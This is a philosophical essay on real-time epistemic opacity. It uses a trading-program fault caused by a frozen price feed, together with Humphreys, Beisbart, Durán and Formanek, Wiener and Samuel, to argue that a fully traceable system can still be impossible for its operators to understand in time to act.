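# Real-time epistemic opacity: when a system's causes can be traced but its operators cannot know them in time

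## The question and the background it needs

Real-time epistemic opacity occurs when the people running a system cannot find out what is going wrong inside it while they could still stop or correct it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to an agent who does not know some of its relevant elements at a given time, and "real-time" adds a deadline for learning them. The condition is most puzzling in systems that follow fixed rules and keep full records, because an investigator can later work out every step of the fault.

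Suppose a trading firm runs a program that buys and sells one company's shares all day. The program receives an average of recent prices through a data feed and compares it with the market price. It sells when the market price is above the average and buys when it is below, because its designers assumed that prices tend to return to the average. At 2:03 one afternoon, it starts selling very fast while the price climbs, so the firm gets less for its shares than it would a minute later.

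Two people at the firm are watching a screen that shows its holdings, its losses and the number of orders per second, all of which look bad. A passing surge of buying would produce this pattern, and so would a mistake in last night's software update, a rival's program that buys whatever this one offers, or a frozen data feed. If the cause is a passing surge, the program is working as designed, and switching it off would make a temporary loss permanent, but if the feed has frozen, every further second of trading makes things worse. By 2:07 the firm has lost several million dollars, and the two people are still comparing explanations.

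The next morning an engineer opens the program's records and finds the cause by lunchtime. The feed had been repeating the same price since 2:02:51, the average had stopped moving, and every sale after that follows from the stale average and the firm's own rules. The line that showed the fault was in the records before the selling began, among tens of thousands of others.

The question is whether all the causes of an event can be traceable even though the operator cannot know them in time for the knowledge to help. The causes are traceable if someone with the records, the rules and enough time could reconstruct the event step by step. This reconstruction has no deadline, so the engineer could have taken a month. The operator has to know while there is still time to prevent the harm, but that knowledge can be incomplete. The two people at the firm needed to know only enough about the afternoon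 to pick an action that worked.

An "operator" here is a person or team responsible for running a system and able to intervene in it, together with their instruments. Including the instruments makes the question harder. If a warning light would have told the two people about the frozen feed within a second, their problem was a missing light. The interesting cases are those in which it is unclear whether any display would have solved the problem.

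### What an operator does

An operator has four tasks during a fault. The first is to observe that something has changed, through a dial, an alarm or a customer's phone call. The operator must then diagnose which of several possible causes is at work, choose among the available actions, and act. Acting may be as quick as pressing a button, but it can take much longer if the operator has to persuade a colleague at another company to do it.

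Each task takes time, and the fault continues while the operator works. The tasks can also fail separately. The two people in the example observed the trouble at once, and with a switch within reach they could have acted in a second. But they got stuck on the diagnosis, and therefore on the choice that depended on it. In practice, operators often try something small, watch what happens, and revise their guess.

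People are given this job because they can cope with events that nobody wrote a rule for. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US share markets, made this point to Congress five days after the Flash Crash, in which US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010), she credited people with the "capacity, flexibility, and creativity to assess and respond to highly unusual events", in contrast to algorithms coded in advance. Her point concerns what people can do, not how long they need to do it.

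### Logs and rules

A log is a file to which a program adds a line whenever something happens. A typical line gives the time, the kind of event and a few details, such as "2:03:11.402, sold 200 shares at $41.07". Markets routinely keep such records. The *Futures Glossary* of the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), includes an automated audit trail of transactions in its definition of an electronic trading facility.

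A log contains only what its designers chose to record. An exchange's log has incoming orders and the resulting trades, but not why anyone sent an order. Those reasons, if they exist in writing, are in the sender's own files. Tracing an event that crosses several firms therefore means collecting several logs and aligning their timestamps.

Behaviour follows from rules and inputs when the program's present state and the next input together fix what the program does next. In symbols, if *s* is the state (everything the program currently has in memory), *x* the input and *a* the action, then

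(*s*ₖ₊₁, *a*ₖ) = *F*(*s*ₖ, *x*ₖ),

where *F* stands for the rules and *k* counts the steps. An investigator who has *F*, the starting state and the full list of inputs in the right order can run the whole thing again and get the same actions, one after another. Even a program that makes random choices fits the scheme, provided the log includes the random numbers. This is what makes a complete reconstruction possible.

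It does not make the behaviour sensible. Automated trading systems, in Schapiro's words, "will follow their coded logic regardless of outcome". It also does not let anyone work out the behaviour in advance, because the inputs come from outside and nobody has them until they arrive. The engineer in the example had the whole afternoon's prices on file, but the operators at 2:03 did not yet have the prices of 2:04.

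### How a sale lowers a price

An order is a commitment to buy or sell up to a certain quantity of something at a certain price or better. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, represent it as three numbers: a price, a size and a time of submission. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades at once at the best price on offer, whatever that is. A stop-loss order stays inactive until the price reaches a level the investor chose beforehand, and the common form then becomes a market order.

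The order book is the set of all orders waiting at a given moment. The highest price among the buy orders is the best bid, the lowest among the sell orders is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. On an electronic market, a software matching algorithm pairs each incoming order with waiting ones, taking the best price first. If two waiting orders have the same price, the older one trades first (*A Theory for Market Impact*, 2008).

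Gould and colleagues work through a small example. The best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $1.53. Buyers are waiting for two lots at $1.50 and one lot at $1.49, with more buyers at $1.48 (a lot is the smallest amount that can be traded). A trader then sells four lots immediately, two at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48. No buyers are left at the two higher prices, so the best bid falls to $1.48 and the spread widens from three cents to five. If a lot is one share, the seller receives $5.97, three cents less than if all four had sold at $1.50.

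The limit on the order makes a large difference, as the same book shows for four-lot sell orders with other limits:

| Lowest price the seller accepts | What happens | Best bid afterwards | Best ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.54 | Nothing trades; the order waits | $1.50 | $1.53 |
| $1.52 | Nothing trades; the order waits as the new best ask | $1.50 | $1.52 |
| $1.50 | Two lots trade; two wait at $1.50 | $1.49 | $1.50 |
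| $1.47 | All four lots trade, down to $1.48 | $1.48 | $1.53 |

Anyone with the list of orders and the matching rules can redo this arithmetic and get the same prices. The list does not include the seller's reason. A person watching the market sees the price fall from $1.50 to $1.48 but cannot tell from that whether the seller had bad news about the company, needed cash, or was running a faulty program.

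Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price much. It depends heavily on how many orders are waiting. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* links it to the density of limit orders at each price. If buyers for ten lots had been waiting at $1.50, the same sale would have left the best bid unchanged. When few buyers are left, a market order to sell keeps going down the book to whatever bids remain. The next bid may be a stub quote, a placeholder of perhaps one cent at which its owner never expected to trade. Stop-loss orders can make this worse, because a sale that lowers the price can trigger a stop-loss order, which lowers the price again and triggers another. According to the CFTC glossary, such a cascade can cause very large price moves if no safety mechanism interrupts it.

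### Who trades, and what they trade

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers. The SEC's *Market Maker* page defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a particular stock regularly and continuously at a publicly quoted price. It offers to sell at a slightly higher price than it offers to buy and earns the difference, in return for the risk of holding shares that are losing value. Some of these firms have a duty to keep quoting when prices fall. Others, Schapiro noted, have no such duty and may withdraw, which removes their orders from the book and reduces liquidity.

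A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. It can be based on wheat or oil, but also on the level of a share index, which lets a trader bet on or against the whole stock market in a single transaction. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of assets, often the shares that make up an index, and issues its own shares, which trade all day like any company's. So a trader can take roughly the same position by buying an index future, a fund or several hundred individual shares. Arbitrage means buying whichever of these is cheaper and selling whichever is more expensive, which keeps their prices close together.

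A trading algorithm is a program that makes some or all of the decisions in a trade. The glossary of the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, uses *algorithmic trading* to cover trading in which a computer automatically determines things like whether to start an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards, with little or no human intervention. A program that only passes orders along to an exchange does not count. The European Union has a similar, broad definition. Under the interpretation in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), a program can qualify if it determines any aspect of the trade beyond routing and later paperwork.

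Many trading algorithms do not need to act quickly. A pension fund with a million shares to sell would push the price down by offering them all at once, so it uses an execution algorithm, which splits the order into many small ones and sends them out over time. SEC staff (2014) count this as algorithmic trading but distinguish it from high-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second.

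The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) found no precise legal definition of the practice, and Schapiro described it by what the firms typically do. They use extremely fast programs and pay to put their servers next to the exchange's. They hold positions very briefly, cancel many orders soon after sending them, and try to end the day with almost no open positions. Some of these firms act as market makers without the formal title, so a slower seller may be relying on liquidity that programs can withdraw within milliseconds.

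The speed, size and interconnection of such markets affect what an operator can know in time. According to Schapiro, by 2010 some exchanges were responding to an order in less than a thousandth of a second on average. US markets produced more than 17 million share trades in a single hour on the afternoon of the Flash Crash. An order for one stock on one exchange can also set off programs that trade other stocks and futures elsewhere within milliseconds.

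## What it means for a process to be opaque to someone at a time

Humphreys developed the idea of epistemic opacity in an argument about computer simulation. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had claimed that simulations raise few new philosophical problems, and Humphreys (2009) disagreed in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Scientists can check every line of a result they derive with pencil and paper. But when they simulate the climate, they have to decide whether to believe a result from calculations so fast and complex that, in Humphreys's view, no person or group can reproduce or understand them in practice.

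He gave two definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent *X* at a time *t* if *X* does not know, at *t*, all of the "epistemically relevant elements" of the process. It is essentially epistemically opaque to *X* if *X*'s nature makes it impossible for *X* to know them all. If *R* is the set of relevant elements and *K*(*X*, *t*) is the set of elements that *X* knows at *t*, the definitions become:

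Opaque to *X* at *t*: *R* ⊈ *K*(*X*, *t*)

Essentially opaque to *X*: *R* ⊆ *K*(*X*, *t*) is impossible at every *t*, given the nature of *X*

A process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its relevant elements at that time. A process that is essentially opaque to someone is opaque to that person at all times, whereas ordinary opacity may last only an hour.

### Who, when, and which elements

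The definitions apply the word "opaque" only to processes, such as a single run of a program. Humphreys held that code becomes a simulation only when it runs. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024) that an algorithm or an equation is therefore not opaque in itself. The trading program with the frozen feed followed the same rules at 1:30, when the feed still worked, as at 2:05. The two people watching it might have explained its trades at 1:30 without difficulty.

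Opacity is also relative to an agent and a time. The selling was opaque to the two people at 2:05 but not to the engineer the next day. San Pedro calls what an agent knows at a given moment the agent's "state of knowledge", which can improve until the process is no longer opaque to the agent. Essential opacity depends only on the agent's capabilities, which San Pedro assumes stay the same.

It is harder to say what belongs to someone's nature. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) consider several readings of "impossible". If it means logically impossible, nothing is essentially opaque, because there is no contradiction in a person checking a trillion steps. A metaphysical reading needs a theory of essences, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and a physical one depends on which physics one adopts. Durán and Formanek settle for the common-sense view that a human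 being acts in finite time and space and has a finite mind. This leaves open how much time to allow, since an hour and a career are both finite. The choice matters a great deal for an operator, but hardly at all for most simulations, because checking them by hand would take longer than any career.

Humphreys explained the "relevant elements" least. He wrote in a footnote that they depend on the kind of process, and illustrated this with the example of a mathematical proof. To accept the theorem, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

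### What people can do in practice

Manfred Stöckler, however, had written that people could, in principle, work out anything in a simulation without a computer, and Frigg and Reiss had imagined a future computer that calculates every state instantly. Humphreys called such remarks a "philosophical fantasy".

Humphreys bases his argument on prediction. A forecast has to arrive before the event, so a weather model is useless for forecasting if it runs more slowly than the weather. The speed of the available machines therefore helps determine what a forecaster can know, whereas logicians can ignore actual running times because they study how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. In a 2004 passage reproduced in the slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, Humphreys went further and called practical constraints, mainly the need for computational speed, the root cause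 of opacity in computational science.

He accepted that arguments about what is possible in principle can prove that some kinds of knowledge are out of reach altogether. But no human being could have unlimited memory or speed, even in principle, so we learn little about human knowledge from the fact that a being with both could follow every step.

The same is true of an operator. Someone could in principle have read the trading firm's whole log at 2:04, but that did not help the two people at the screen. Yet the fault was not essentially opaque to them, because a colleague with ordinary human abilities found it the next morning. The operator's problem therefore falls between the two definitions. It is worse than not happening to know something, but it is not permanent, so a description of it has to include a deadline.

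A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) comes closer, describing opacity as the inability to survey a process "in a timely manner to the decision-maker or responsible agent". This description includes both the deadline and the person responsible, but it still requires surveying the steps from input to output, which may be far more than an operator needs.

### One missing element is enough

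The weaker definition has the awkward consequence that nearly every process is opaque to the person carrying it out. *X* has to know all the relevant elements, so a single gap makes the process opaque. Baking, for example, is opaque to a baker who knows the recipe, the flour and the oven but not the exact humidity of the kitchen.

One could try to avoid this problem by being strict about which elements count as relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that this is difficult even for simulations. Suppose a scientist divides a climate simulation into a few large pieces, such as the state of the model at each date. Every piece is relevant, but she can know them all because they appear in the output. If she divides it into single additions instead, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the simulation may not count as opaque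 under the definition.

Beisbart also finds the word "know" unclear. Knowing an element of a computation could mean knowing that it took place, what it was for, what its inputs and outputs were, or whether its result was correct. The two people at the trading firm knew that the program was selling and what rule it was supposed to follow, but not whether the average in that rule was still an average of recent prices.

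San Pedro's remedy is to treat opacity as a matter of degree. A process can become less opaque to someone over a week as she learns about it, and on any given day it may be less opaque to an expert than to a beginner. Essential opacity also has degrees, but learning cannot reduce it below a minimum set by the agent's capacities.

His example is a pendulum of length *L* swinging through an angle *θ*. If *g* is the strength of gravity, the motion follows the equation

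d²*θ*/d*t*² + (*g*/*L*) sin *θ* = 0.

For swings of any size, San Pedro treats this as a job for a computer, which calculates the motion numerically. For small swings, however, sin *θ* is almost equal to *θ* (in radians). Replacing one with the other gives an equation with a simple exact solution,

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cos(√(*g*/*L*) *t*),

where *θ*₀ is the angle from which someone releases the pendulum. A student can check each step of this by hand. Someone who knew which approximation to make has turned an opaque process into a transparent one.

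San Pedro considers the objection that the simplified version is no longer a computer simulation. He replies that it still is one if "simulation" includes choosing and simplifying the model. He takes more seriously the worry that the expert's knowledge may itself be opaque, in which case the opacity has only moved from the simulation to that knowledge.

Another difficulty for operators is that the approximation works only near the resting position. It overstates sin *θ* by about half a percent at 10 degrees and by 57 percent at 90. People who run a system also have a simplified version of it in mind, such as "it sells when the price is above the average". That version may be excellent while the system stays near its usual state, but a fault can take the system far from it.

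San Pedro leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity. The obvious measure, the share of relevant elements that someone knows, would be misleading during a fault. The two people could have known 9,999 of 10,000 relevant facts, lacking only the one about the feed. The process would then have been almost transparent to them by that measure, but they still could not have decided what to do.

### Secrecy, training and learned models

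The weaker definition also does not distinguish between reasons for lacking the knowledge. A journalist barred from the firm's building does not know the relevant elements, and neither does a new employee who cannot read code. Their problems have little in common with those of the two people at the screen.

Jenna Burrell's paper *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Companies or governments may keep a system secret. People may lack the technical training to understand it. Or the program may have learned its own rules from data, in a form that even experts find hard to interpret. Vaassen, who writes about what is morally wrong with unexplained automated decisions, lists similar sources of opacity.

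The trading firm had none of these problems. It owned the program, its staff could read the code, and the rule about the average was short. If the market and the program had stopped for a day at 2:03, the two people or a colleague could have found the fault with the access and training they already had. Extra time would not have helped the journalist, and it would have helped the new employee only if he had used it to learn programming.

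Learned models are a less clear case. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* regards Burrell's category for them as a variant of Humphreys's opacity, and in both, people cannot follow the steps from input to output. But having more time may not remove the opacity of a learned model. At present, according to Crooked Timber, neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a large language model's output in real time, and it is not obvious that they could always do so afterwards. With a complete record of the model's arithmetic, an investigator could repeat the calculation but might not be able to explain it.

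These problems can also occur together. If a rival's program had caused the trading firm's trouble, the rival's rules would have been secret, and a day's pause would not have revealed them. An investigator with the power to demand the rival's files might still have traced the whole event.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Beisbart thinks it odd to call a process opaque to people who fail to know about it only because they have not looked. He defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, so there has to be a barrier. If the trading log had been open on the desk with the faulty line in red while the two people were at lunch, the process would have been opaque to them under Humphreys's weaker definition but not under Beisbart's.

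He includes understanding because a person can know all the steps and still be puzzled. He imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked the simulation as a piece of reasoning. She knows that a certain variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not see that the earlier value, together with two other variables, is the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to work out what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

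Beisbart's real example is HadCM3, a British climate model that projected a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Researchers can know in outline why it produced that figure, because they know the starting conditions and the model's equations and can test whether the program solves those equations well enough. But they would find it extremely difficult to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. They can change how it treats clouds and run it again, but that takes time. Beisbart cites a figure of about four hours for a low-resolution version to simulate one month on one kind of processor.

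This emphasis on "what would happen if" suits operators well. Someone about to switch off a trading program wants to know what will happen if she does and if she doesn't. Beisbart's standard of difficulty suits operators less well, because he measures it by average scientists who have just built a simulation and are applying it for the first time, and he excludes people who have learned a great deal from running it often. Operators may have watched the same system for years, and what is difficult for them depends on that experience and on how much time they have.

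In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects to the habit of explaining opacity by people's limitations. He argues that the opacity of some simulations and machine-learning processes does not arise from the agent's limitations and does not change when those limitations do. He calls such cases "agent-neutral" or "agent-independent".

The number of possible routes through a program might be a source of opacity that lies in the program rather than in the agent. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no branches has 2¹⁰⁰ routes, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that tested a billion of them per second would need some 40 trillion years to test them all. A better tester would hardly help. Humphreys could answer that this is still a limit of the agent, though one that all real agents share.

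Information that does not exist yet is a cleaner example, because even a quicker or cleverer person could not have it. At 2:03, nobody can know the 2:04 prices. They are available a minute later, so not knowing them at 2:03 hinders the operator but not the investigator.

In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Newman (2015) blames opacity on the people who build the software. He accepts that nobody can check every route through a large program but denies that anyone needs to. Good engineers divide a program into manageable components with clear boundaries, which makes errors easier to recognise and correct. Software becomes opaque when builders let those boundaries blur, inherit features that are hard to alter, or patch code together just to get it working. Engineers call the result of such shortcuts "technical debt", because builders save time at the start but lose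 more later to errors and maintenance.

Newman cites a study of defects in a large commercial system that went through many versions. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one component. They were also six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. This is good evidence that some faults are much harder to remove than others because of where they are in the system's structure. It does not show that a better structure would have prevented the faults that were hard to remove.

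Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces opacity. Programmers deliberately hide a component's inner details so that others can use it without thinking about them. This is sensible, but it means that the people using the component don't know those details. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't software malfunction?*, dispute the related view that every software failure is a design error. That view assumes that software is self-contained and determines what the machine does. They argue that modern software and computers are too complex for this to be true, and that there is often no single answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

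Newman's view is most convincing where one organisation controls the whole system and could have built it differently, so the 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital is a fair test of it. It is less convincing for a market where hundreds of firms' programs interact, because nobody designed the whole or can reorganise it.

### Trusting a process that nobody has checked

Durán and Formanek ask what entitles scientists to rely on simulations that they cannot check step by step. They treat a simulation as an argument that leads from assumptions to a result. The simulation is opaque to someone who does not have access to all the steps and cannot survey them. A person may lack access because the computer produces and discards the steps too quickly, or because her memory is too small. Even with full access, she may not have time to check every step. The people at the trading firm had access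 to the crucial line in their records, but they could not survey tens of thousands of lines in four minutes.

Durán and Formanek's answer is "computational reliabilism", which adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which is likely to make a good cup tomorrow if it made one today. Similarly, a scientist may believe a simulation's result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time, even though she has not followed the computation.

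She does need evidence that the simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of it:

- Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis looks for results that several different models share.
- A history of successes and failures shows how similar simulations have performed before.
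- Experts can judge whether the simulation is sound, though Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself.

Each source has to be reliable as well. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

Evidence of this sort could justify a firm in switching on a trading program in the morning, but it is much less useful at 2:03, when the two people need to know whether this is one of the days the program fails. Its good record makes a failure less likely, but does not show whether the feed has frozen. If the record comes entirely from calm markets, it may even mislead them into waiting.

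An operator can act on an alarm whose workings are opaque to her, provided that someone has tested it and it rarely misses a fault or sounds when there is none. Similarly, people leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds, though few of them could explain how the sensor works.

### What an operator needs to know

All these accounts concern someone who wants to know whether a result is right or why it came about, so any step that could have made the result wrong is relevant to her. An operator instead wants to prevent harm, so a fact is relevant to him if it would change what he ought to do.

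The difference is easiest to see with the four explanations the two people were considering. Suppose leaving the program on is best if the cause is a passing surge of buying, and switching it off is better than leaving it on in the other three cases. Suppose also that a better-equipped firm could restore the previous version of the software or change to a backup feed.

| Cause | Best action with only an off switch | Best action with more options |
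|---|---|---|
| Passing surge of buying | Leave the program on | Leave the program on |
| Mistake in the software update | Switch it off | Restore the previous version |
| Rival's program | Switch it off | Switch it off |
| Frozen feed | Switch it off | Change to the backup feed |

With only an off switch, the operator has to tell the surge from everything else, but he doesn't need to know which of the other three causes is at work. The engineer will care about that the next morning. If *c* is the cause and *a*\*(*c*) is the best available action for it, the operator needs to know *a*\*(*c*) but often doesn't need to know *c*. With more options, he must make more distinctions to get the best outcome, though he can still use the off switch when he can't make them in time.

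Some facts are relevant to the operator but not to the scientist. The operator may need to know how fast the losses are growing, whether the off switch works, and whether anyone at the exchange will answer the phone. These facts have no bearing on whether the program calculated its average correctly.

A process can therefore be thoroughly opaque in Humphreys's sense and still be manageable. Most drivers could not describe what happens inside an engine, but they know to stop when the oil light comes on. Conversely, an operator might know every rule of a trading program and every step it has taken so far, and still not know whether to switch it off, because that depends on what other traders do in the next minute.

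Beisbart noticed a risk in tying relevance to a person's purpose. If only the things that interest someone are relevant to her, a process can never be opaque to a person who takes no interest in it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, accepts that people's interests and expectations differ and that there is often no universal standard of relevance. For operators, though, the job sets a standard. They are there to prevent certain harms, so the facts that bear on those harms are relevant whether or not the person on duty cares about them.

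### One person, a team, or a team with its instruments

Humphreys claimed that "no human or group of humans" could follow most simulations, so he allowed *X* to be a group. Groups do know things that none of their members know alone. During the French Revolution, Prony led a project in which many human computers produced enormous mathematical tables, according to the essay on the division of labour. Each computer needed to understand only her own step, so the whole process could be opaque to her. In principle it was not opaque to the leading mathematician, who could check any part of it.

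The essay compares Prony's project with a passage from Adam Smith, who wrote that the number of people who help to provide for an ordinary labourer "exceeds all computation". Those people work in many different trades, and no mathematician directs them. A modern market is more like Smith's example than Prony's project.

Even a small team has to pool its knowledge. Suppose one of the two people at the trading firm remembers that the feed froze last month, while the other has noticed that the average is not moving. Between them they have nearly solved the problem, but neither will act until one of them speaks. If *K*(*X*, *t*) included everything that any member knows, the team would count as well informed while its members were still guessing. What the members have told one another by *t* is a better measure of what the team can use.

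Instruments raise the same issue more sharply. Beisbart mentions the view that the real knower may now be a human coupled with a machine, but leaves open what opacity would mean for such a pair. *X* cannot include the whole of the firm's computer system. That system had the crucial line at 2:02:51, before the selling began, so the fault would never have been opaque to *X*, even though the firm's staff were still guessing at 2:07. But *X* must include some instruments, because without any the two people could not have seen a single order, and almost every electronic system would be opaque to everyone.

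A reasonable middle course is to count what an instrument has delivered to the people in a form they can use for their decision. A light marked "feed frozen" counts as soon as it comes on. A line in a log counts once somebody has found it, perhaps with a search program. By this standard, the fault was opaque at 2:05 to the two people together with their screen. It might not have been if the screen had also shown how long the incoming price had been unchanged.

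## Tracing causes later and knowing them in time

Humphreys's definitions leave out the deadline that the two people at the screen had to meet. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication that he named cybernetics, had already written about such a deadline half a century earlier. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was answering people who believed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. They inferred that people can interfere with a machine and change its course at any time. Wiener's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

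1. In principle, people may be able to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour "sooner or later".
2. It does not follow that they can do so in much less time than the machine needs to run, or even within a given number of years or generations.
3. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people.
4. People may therefore understand how a machine did its task only long after it has finished.
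5. Their criticism of the machine may then come too late to prevent any harm.
6. To prevent disasters, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

Wiener can concede so much at the start because the rest of his argument works even if people can eventually trace every cause. But he shows only that understanding may come too late. How often it does depends on the particular machine and the people who run it.

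The demand that understanding keep pace is also stronger than necessary. Wiener illustrates it with a driver who understands the wall ahead but reacts too slowly and hits it. Later in the article, Wiener asks for less when he writes that people may lack the "information" or the "data" to intervene, which is closer to an operator's problem.

Much of the article concerns machines that learn. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. He thought learning methods keep designers and operators from effectively understanding many of the machine's steps while there is still time to intervene. The argument about time also applies to programs that don't learn. The trading firm's program followed one short, fixed rule, and the two people still fell behind it.

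### The power to act and the information to use it

Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot sense the body's position or the tension in muscles and tendons, and so cannot stand up. People act by feedback. They move, sense the result and correct the movement. Someone who can move but cannot sense the result may be as helpless as someone with paralysis.

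The two people at the trading firm had an off switch within reach, but they could not tell from their screen whether they should use it. Installing a second switch after that afternoon would not fix the problem, because they would still lack the information to decide whether to use either one.

The comparison is imperfect because the patient's missing signals never arrive, whereas the firm had the crucial line in its records all along. Wiener's other example, the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, fits better. A boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener supposes that the right charm is somewhere in the master's library and the boy has to look for it, so he might drown before he finds it.

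The problem can also arise without great speed. Wiener imagines a factory whose owner has set it to produce as many bottles as possible. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. According to Wiener, this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, regardless of which is faster.

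When a machine's actions are too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, he advises making quite sure beforehand that the machine has the purpose people really want. This would have helped the bottle manufacturer, but not the trading firm, whose program had an acceptable purpose and a broken input.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a famous checkers program, replied to Wiener in the journal *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from infrequent malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to the passage reproduced on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version of the sentence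 that Samuel directs at Wiener by name.

If Samuel is right, every sale by the trading program came from a rule its designers wrote and prices it received. That gives us good reason to expect that an investigator can trace the sales, but we still don't know how long the tracing will take. Someone who asks a calculator to multiply two twelve-digit numbers has put in everything the answer depends on and still doesn't know the answer.

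In 1950, Alan Turing asked the related question of whether computers can "take us by surprise" (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Can computers surprise us?*, 2021). A machine that originates nothing can still surprise its designer, because whether a result surprises people depends on what they have worked out by the time it appears.

The source of each input also matters. The designers supplied the trading rule, but other firms' orders produced the 2:04 prices, and a faulty feed supplied the repeated price. Even if every input came from a person, the operator might never have met most of those people. Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also a problem here, because dealing with malfunctions is one of the main reasons for having an operator.

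Samuel's reply does count against other parts of Wiener's article, such as the claim that learning machines show originality and the warning that they might come to dominate people. Wiener invited this reply by rejecting the opposing view "in its entirety", when he needed to reject only the inference that people can intervene at any time in whatever they have made. Even if Samuel is right about where a machine's behaviour originates, Wiener can still be right about when people understand it.

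Samuel (1981) held to his view in comments on an earlier paper by Wiener. He described the 1960 article as an example of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks Wiener showed such disasters to be likely. But in the same comments, Samuel credited the computer with a million times the speed of the brain and counted this among its advantages. He did not discuss how this difference affects a person who has to supervise the computer.

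### A working definition

Wiener's point can be made more exact with the operator's four tasks. Let *W* be the intervention window, which runs from the start of a fault to the last moment at which acting would still prevent the harm. A fault is opaque in real time to an operator if

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + *T*₄ > *W*, although *T*₄ ≤ *W*,

where *T*₁ is the time the operator needs to detect the trouble, *T*₂ the time to diagnose it, *T*₃ the time to choose an action and *T*₄ the time to carry it out. If the tasks overlap, or the operator goes back and forth between them, the total elapsed time replaces the sum.

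The condition on *T*₄ separates ataxia from paralysis. A driver who needs forty metres to stop can't avoid a wall twenty metres away by braking, whatever she knows. A fault is opaque in real time only if the operator could have acted within the window but could not find out in time what to do.

The times are the shortest the operator can manage with the available training and instruments, so a fault does not count as opaque just because someone was asleep. *T*₂ includes only the diagnosis needed for the choice, so it is close to zero if switching off is best whatever the cause. An operator who presses the right button by guessing may prevent the harm, but the fault was still opaque to her.

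Suppose the trading firm wanted to avoid losing $1 million, and its losses reached that amount at 2:05:00. The feed froze at 2:02:51, so the window lasted 129 seconds. The two people noticed the trouble nine seconds after the freeze, at 2:03:00, and pressing the switch would have taken one more second. That left 119 seconds to diagnose the problem and choose what to do, but at 2:07 they were still comparing explanations.

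If the harm is instead a second afternoon of losses from the same frozen feed, the window lasts almost 24 hours, and the engineer finds the cause by lunchtime. Whether the fault is opaque therefore depends on the window, since the fault, the system and the records are the same in both cases.

*Update Opacity* (2026), which concerns AI systems that answer the same question differently after an update, gives a medical example. A clinician may have access to an update's documentation but no realistic chance of reading it during acute care, even though she might read it easily that evening.

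A fully traceable system can still meet the definition of real-time opacity. The definition requires only that the operator's tasks take longer than the window *W*, while tracing has no deadline and someone other than the operator can do it.

Operators can also know enough about an event to act in time even if investigators can never trace its cause. For example, a smoke alarm can prompt a building's operator to evacuate everyone before the fire destroys all evidence of how it began.

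### Schliesser's deadline

The philosopher Eric Schliesser uses the phrase "in a timely manner" to describe opacity in his Crooked Timber post *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026). He presents his description as a paraphrase of Humphreys, but the Humphreys definition quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) has no clause about timeliness.

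Humphreys's 2004 description doesn't mention a deadline either. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes its statement that most steps of many simulations are "not open to direct inspection and verification". Even Schliesser's paraphrase in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* leaves out the clause about timeliness. Humphreys did care about deadlines when he discussed forecasting, so Schliesser's addition fits Humphreys's wider argument, but it is still Schliesser's reading. It makes the definition more useful for operators.

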